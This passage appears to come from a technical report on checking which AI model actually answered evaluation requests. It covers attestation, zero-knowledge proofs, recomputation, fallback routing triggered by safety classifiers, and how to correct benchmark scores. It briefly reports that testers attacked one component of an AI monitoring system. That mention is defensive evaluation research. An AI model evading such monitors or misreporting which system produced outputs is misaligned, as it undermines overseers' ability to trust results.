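Servers running the correct model will still occasionally produce different tokens, when the random number falls very close to a boundary. Different models can also produce many of the same tokens by chance, so Token-DiFR has to assess many tokens together. *DiFR* reports that Token-DiFR detected a 4-bit copy of a model within 300 tokens, while Activation-DiFR, which compares activations, needed only two. If a test's answers are 100 tokens long, Token-DiFR would need about three answers from such a copy, and might miss a single answer from it mixed in with genuine ones. Activation-DiFR can judge each answer separately, but the provider has to record extra data while generating the answers.

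Verification takes more computation as the sample grows. Rerunning 5% of the answers takes less than 5% of the original computation, because processing an existing answer takes less computation than generating it. But the verifier needs hardware that can hold the whole model.

Rerunning a sample of outputs also requires the weights, the full prompt and the seed, which customers of a closed model don't have. The developer could give them to an auditor or a government institute, but the public would then have to trust that organization's word. Alternatively, a secure enclave could rerun the sample and publish a signed result. This would be affordable for a small sample even if the enclave were expensive, and the provider would not have to change the hardware that serves its customers.

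### What the proofs leave out

Attestation of a server covers only the requests that server handles. Suppose evaluators check a server's signed report before a run and then send 500 requests to the provider, but a router passes 460 to that server and 40 to another model. The report is still true, but the evaluators can't tell from it that another model answered 40 of their requests.

To close this gap, evaluators need a proof for each reply. The signature in *Attestable Audits* covers the prompt, the reply and the model's hash together, so the 40 answers would have no valid signature. If the evaluators rely on an encrypted connection instead, it must end inside the enclave. If a gateway decrypts the request and forwards it, the connection no longer shows that the reply came from the enclave. A zero-knowledge proof can pass through any number of gateways, because the evaluator checks it against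 the commitment, regardless of which machine sent it.

Safeguards cause a similar problem. If a classifier blocks a request, the model produces no reply whose origin could be proved. Song's system doesn't cover outside classifiers or summaries of the model's reasoning written by another model, but Song suggests that a provider could publish a separate commitment for each of them. In an enclave, the provider can include the classifier in the software that the processor measures. Without one of these arrangements, evaluators running a refusal test can prove which model wrote the answers but not which system blocked the other requests.

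The methods compare as follows:

| | Secure hardware | Zero-knowledge proof | Recomputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom or what to trust | The chip's manufacturer | The mathematics and the checking software | Whoever reruns the answers |
| Extra computation | About 3% on a busy GPU | 72 to 94 times normal inference for FlashProve | One pass over each sampled answer |
| Model size | 8 billion parameters in both tests above | 400 billion parameters | Any model the verifier can run |
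| Hidden system prompt | Covered if the measured files include it | Covered in Song's design | Covered if the verifier receives it |
| Router | Covered only if each reply has a signature | Covered if each reply has a proof | Covered for the sampled answers |
| Safeguards | Covered if they run inside the enclave | Need their own commitments | Covered only if the verifier reruns them |

Evaluators who run open weights on their own machines rarely need secure hardware or cryptography to confirm for themselves which model ran, since they can inspect the files and the memory. If they have to convince others, they can publish the answers with their seeds and let readers rerun a sample. For a closed model, secure hardware is the most practical choice today because it adds little overhead and can run the ordinary floating-point model. Evaluators should ask for a signature on every reply and report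 how many replies lacked one.

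## Correcting and reporting a result when another model answered

When evaluators learn that another model answered some of the requests, they have to find out which answers it wrote and which conclusions the remaining answers support. If they kept every answer along with the name of the model that produced it, they mostly need to sort the answers and do a short rerun. Otherwise, they may only be able to report a range of possible scores.

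### Seven steps after a mismatch

Suppose evaluators publish a score of 117 out of 200, or 58.5%. A month later, they notice in the logs that the previous version of the model answered 16 of the questions.

1. They stop every run that uses the same settings, and copy the logs, settings, cache and raw responses before anyone repairs anything. A leftover environment variable, for example, disappears as soon as someone corrects it.
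2. They date the start of the fault. It lies between the last request that they know reached the intended model and the first that they know reached another. The answers in between are in doubt.
3. They look for other results from the same period or with the same settings. The Open LLM Leaderboard's team reran 150 models after its mistake and still missed one.
4. They sort the answers by served model.
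5. They rerun the affected items if the intended model is still available.
6. They calculate limits for whatever they can't rerun.
7. They correct every document that used the number, including other people's where they can.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) gives similar but briefer advice. The network, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, tells evaluators to document each problem, decide whether to rerun the affected parts of the evaluation, and record what they did.

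When sorting results, evaluators need a separate group for items that more than one model worked on. LatchBio, which tests models on biological data analysis, found that on several of its benchmarks, most of Claude Fable 5.1's refusals came after the model had started work. In the median case, it had already written about 1,900 tokens and run four commands. If a fallback model then finishes the task, the result can't be attributed to either model alone. Evaluators should rerun such tasks from the beginning, because the later steps depend on the earlier ones.

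Evaluators should also rerun every affected item, including those the wrong model got right. In the example, the previous version answered 6 of its 16 questions correctly. If the evaluators reran only the ten failures, and the intended model had a 60% chance on each, they would get 6 more correct answers on average, for a total of 12 out of 16. A full rerun would average 9.6.

Suppose the intended model gets 9 correct answers in the full rerun of the other 16 questions. It got 111 right among the 184 it answered the first time, so its corrected score is 120 out of 200, or 60.0%. That is only 1.5 points above the published 58.5%, but the developer in the first section's example had promised extra protections if the score reached 59%. Whoever decided that the model didn't need those protections therefore has to be told about the correction.

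A useful correction notice gives the old score alongside the new one, so that readers who have quoted the old score can recognise it. It also gives the number of affected items, the dates and cause of the fault, and any conclusions that change.

### Limits on the score when a rerun is impossible

If the provider has withdrawn the model and nobody kept the individual answers, the evaluators may know only the published score, S, and the share of answers that came from another model, r. Let A be the intended model's accuracy on the items it answered, and B the other model's accuracy on the rest. As before,

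S = (1 − r)A + rB, so A = (S − rB)/(1 − r).

B is unknown, but it can't be below 0 or above 1. Putting in those two values gives

(S − r)/(1 − r) ≤ A ≤ S/(1 − r).

A negative lower limit becomes 0, and an upper limit above 1 becomes 1. In the example, S is 58.5% and r is 8%, so A lies between 54.9% and 63.6%. The true value was 111/184, or 60.3%.

Before this trimming, the width of the range is r/(1 − r), or 8.7 points when r is 8% and 100 points when r is 50%. If another model answered half the items, a total score of 50% is compatible with any value of A from 0 to 100%, and a score of 70% shows only that A is at least 40%. Evaluators who are unsure of r should use its largest plausible value, because the range widens in both directions as r grows.

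Knowing something about the other model's accuracy narrows the range for A considerably. If the evaluators are confident that the previous version got between 30% and 50% of its questions right, the range shrinks to between 59.2% and 61.0%. These limits don't include sampling error, which adds about 7 points in each direction with 184 questions.

A is also only the accuracy on the items that the intended model answered. The intended model's score on the whole test could be as low as S − r, if the other model got every diverted question right and the intended model would have got them all wrong, or as high as S + r if the reverse is true. In the example, the range is 50.5% to 66.5%. Someone deciding about the 59% threshold should assume 66.5% until a rerun is possible.

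A is still a fair estimate for the whole test if a faulty load balancer diverted requests at random, but not if safety classifiers diverted requests on particular subjects. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same weights, provides some evidence of this. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests coding tasks done by typing commands, Mythos 5 scored 88.0%, Opus 4.8 scored 82.7%, and Fable 5 scored 84.3%. In 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts, Opus 4.8 took over for the rest of the task.

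If those attempts had been a random sample, and Opus 4.8 had done as well on them as on the full test, Fable 5 would have scored about 1.1 points (0.209 × 5.3) lower than Mythos 5. It scored 3.7 points lower. Opus 4.8 may be weaker on the tasks that trigger the classifiers, or taking over halfway may be a disadvantage. The larger gap may also be due to chance, because the standard error of the difference is about 2.3 points if each model made 445 attempts, the number Anthropic gives for Mythos 5.

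### Vals AI's two scores for Claude Fable 5

Readers can narrow the range considerably if the evaluators also publish a score that counts every diverted item as a failure. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Vals AI did this for Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond. Fable 5 scored 93.18% and ranked second when Opus 4.8 answered the questions Fable 5 refused, but it scored 55.56% and ranked 94th when refusals counted as failures.

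The second score is the share of all the questions that Fable 5 itself answered correctly. If Fable 5 refused the same questions in both cases, Opus 4.8's correct answers account for the difference of 93.18 − 55.56 = 37.62 points. The refusals would be the same if Vals AI scored one set of answers in two ways, as it seems to have done.

Opus 4.8 received only the questions Fable 5 refused and answered 37.6% of the test correctly, so Fable 5 refused at least 37.6%. Fable 5 itself answered 55.56% of the test correctly, so it refused at most 44.4%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered was therefore between 89% (55.56/62.38) and 100%.

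The score the weights would have got on the whole test is much less certain. If Fable 5 refused 44.4% of the questions, that score could be anywhere from 55.56% to 100%, depending on how many of the refused questions it would have got right.

Anthropic can settle most of this because it can run the weights without those safeguards. It reports that Mythos 5 scored 94.1% on GPQA Diamond, averaged over five trials. Vals AI may have used different prompts, but its blended score was evidently close to what the weights can do. That was partly luck, because both models get nearly all of these questions right. Anthropic plans to stop reporting the test because the top scores are too close together. The 55.56% is about 39 points too low as a measure of the weights, but it shows how often a customer without the fallback would get a correct answer.

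For its successor, Fable 5.1, Vals AI also published the number of diverted tasks, so nobody needs to estimate r. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives scores with Claude Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 as fallbacks, and the scores with every task they helped on counted as a failure. Converting the percentages into numbers of tasks gives:

| | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | SRE Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks passed, with fallbacks | 227 of 267 (85.02%) | 60 of 262 (22.90%) |
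| Tasks on which a fallback helped | 23 | 195 |
| Passed among those | 16 of 23 (70%) | 32 of 195 (16%) |
| Passed by Fable 5.1 alone | 211 of 244 (86.5%) | 28 of 67 (41.8%) |
| Range for the row above, from the blended score and r only | 83.6% to 93.0% | 0% to 89.6% |
| Range for the weights on the whole test | 79.0% to 87.6% | 10.7% to 85.1% |

On Terminal-Bench, any of these methods gives a usable answer. On SRE Bench, the blended score alone would leave almost any score possible for the model, but the second score gives an exact figure for the 67 tasks that Fable 5.1 handled alone. It solved those tasks much more often than the headline 22.90% suggests. The range for its score on the whole test is still 74 points wide, and further arithmetic can't narrow it, because fallback models worked on nearly three quarters of the tasks.

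Evaluators should therefore publish three numbers together for each test: the blended score, the score with diverted items counted as failures, and the number of diverted items. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) still lists 93.18%, with a note that Opus 4.8 handled the refused tasks and that this mainly affected four tests, including GPQA. Copying the score into another table without the note would make it misleading.

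### Corrections that developers and evaluators have published

Anthropic published its *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The next day, it removed a quotation that it had attributed to Mythos Preview but that "actually came from Claude Opus 4.6". The quotation was in a section of anecdotes, so no score changed.

The correction was fast and names the model that wrote the text, but Anthropic doesn't explain how the mix-up happened. The chapter consists largely of striking outputs that staff supplied from their own testing, and people who copy text from a chat window easily lose track of which model wrote it. Without an explanation, readers can't judge whether the same mistake could have affected the other excerpts. Storing a request ID with each quotation would let the editors check them all.

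Two days after publishing the card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic changed "Mythos" to "Fable" on figures in three sections, including those on two coding tests. The two models have the same weights, but readers use the label to judge whether the safeguards and the fallback were on. Two weeks later, Anthropic corrected its description of a third test. The description had included a grading change that wasn't yet in the runs behind the published scores. A manifest with the version of the scoring code would have exposed that error.

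Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview had a similar fault. Three days after publication, Anthropic clarified that its testers had attacked one key component of a monitoring system, not the full system. The tests may have been sound, but a result for one component doesn't show how well the whole system resists attack.

A score can also be corrected in one document but not in another. On 5 August 2025, Anthropic published the right numbers for a test called Claude Code Impossible Tasks in an addendum about Claude Opus 4.1, but it didn't fix the wrong ones in its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 until 2 September. For four weeks, anyone who read only the system card had no warning that the numbers were wrong. The changelog gives no cause, so there is no reason to think that another model had answered. The delay is still a good argument for keeping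 a list of every place where a score appears.

METR's best-known correction was to its analysis. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human. In March 2026, it fixed a mistake in how it fitted the curve behind these estimates. In its update log, METR described this only as a mistake "that affected our measurements". METR (2026) later explained that the fix had lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20%. The log entry should have included that figure, because people who had quoted the old numbers would look there first. METR does label results from its older set of tasks separately, so that readers don't confuse them with current ones.

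Outsiders can sometimes correct a result themselves. Epoch AI stores the prompt, response and score for every question in its benchmark runs and shows them in a public log viewer. If someone later finds that an endpoint was faulty for part of a run, outsiders can remove the affected questions and recalculate the score.

### What the guidance requires about the model's identity

Under the International Network's July 2026 guidance, outside evaluators should record the model's version, the provider, the version of the evaluation code and all relevant settings, keep full logs of the model's and the grader's answers, and document whether safeguards were on. The evaluators supply all of this information themselves, so someone who bought access to "GPT-5" from a dishonest reseller could record that name and the reseller's in good faith and comply fully, even if another model had answered.

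The guidance includes one check that could expose a wrong model. The International Network warns that a host may serve a model in a degraded state, and recommends that evaluators run a small exploratory set and compare the early results with the developer's published scores. Elsewhere in the guidance, an exploratory set has perhaps two to five items.

Five items are enough to catch a stub. On four-option multiple-choice questions, a stub that answers at random has only a 1.6% chance of getting at least four right. But five items are far too few to catch an older version of the model. If the intended model scores 90% and the older one 80%, the intended model gets at least four right 92% of the time and the older one 74% of the time. Evaluators who want to rule out the older version need one of the larger tests described earlier.

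The guidance also doesn't cover tests of how models tend to behave or tests of safeguards, including refusal tests. It refers readers elsewhere for most of the extra problems that agents raise. Evaluators should still apply the same record-keeping rules to refusal tests, because a stub can score so well on them.

The network's document builds on NIST AI 800-2, voluntary guidance for developers, companies that use AI, and outside evaluators. One of the guidance's three parts covers analysing and reporting results. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced the guidance as a draft in January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March. In July, the network was still linking to the initial draft.

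The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has a stricter standard. According to the International Network, an appendix to the Code's safety and security chapter requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. An evaluation has internal validity if its result reflects the model's performance and not a fault in the test. A developer could hardly demonstrate internal validity if another model might have written the answers. But a regulator might well accept a log of served model names, even though the log is still the operator's own statement.

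Evaluators can go beyond these requirements by stating how they know which model answered. "The served name matched in all 500 responses" is much stronger evidence than "we requested this model by name", and a hash of the weights or a signature on each reply is stronger still. If they didn't check, they should report that too.
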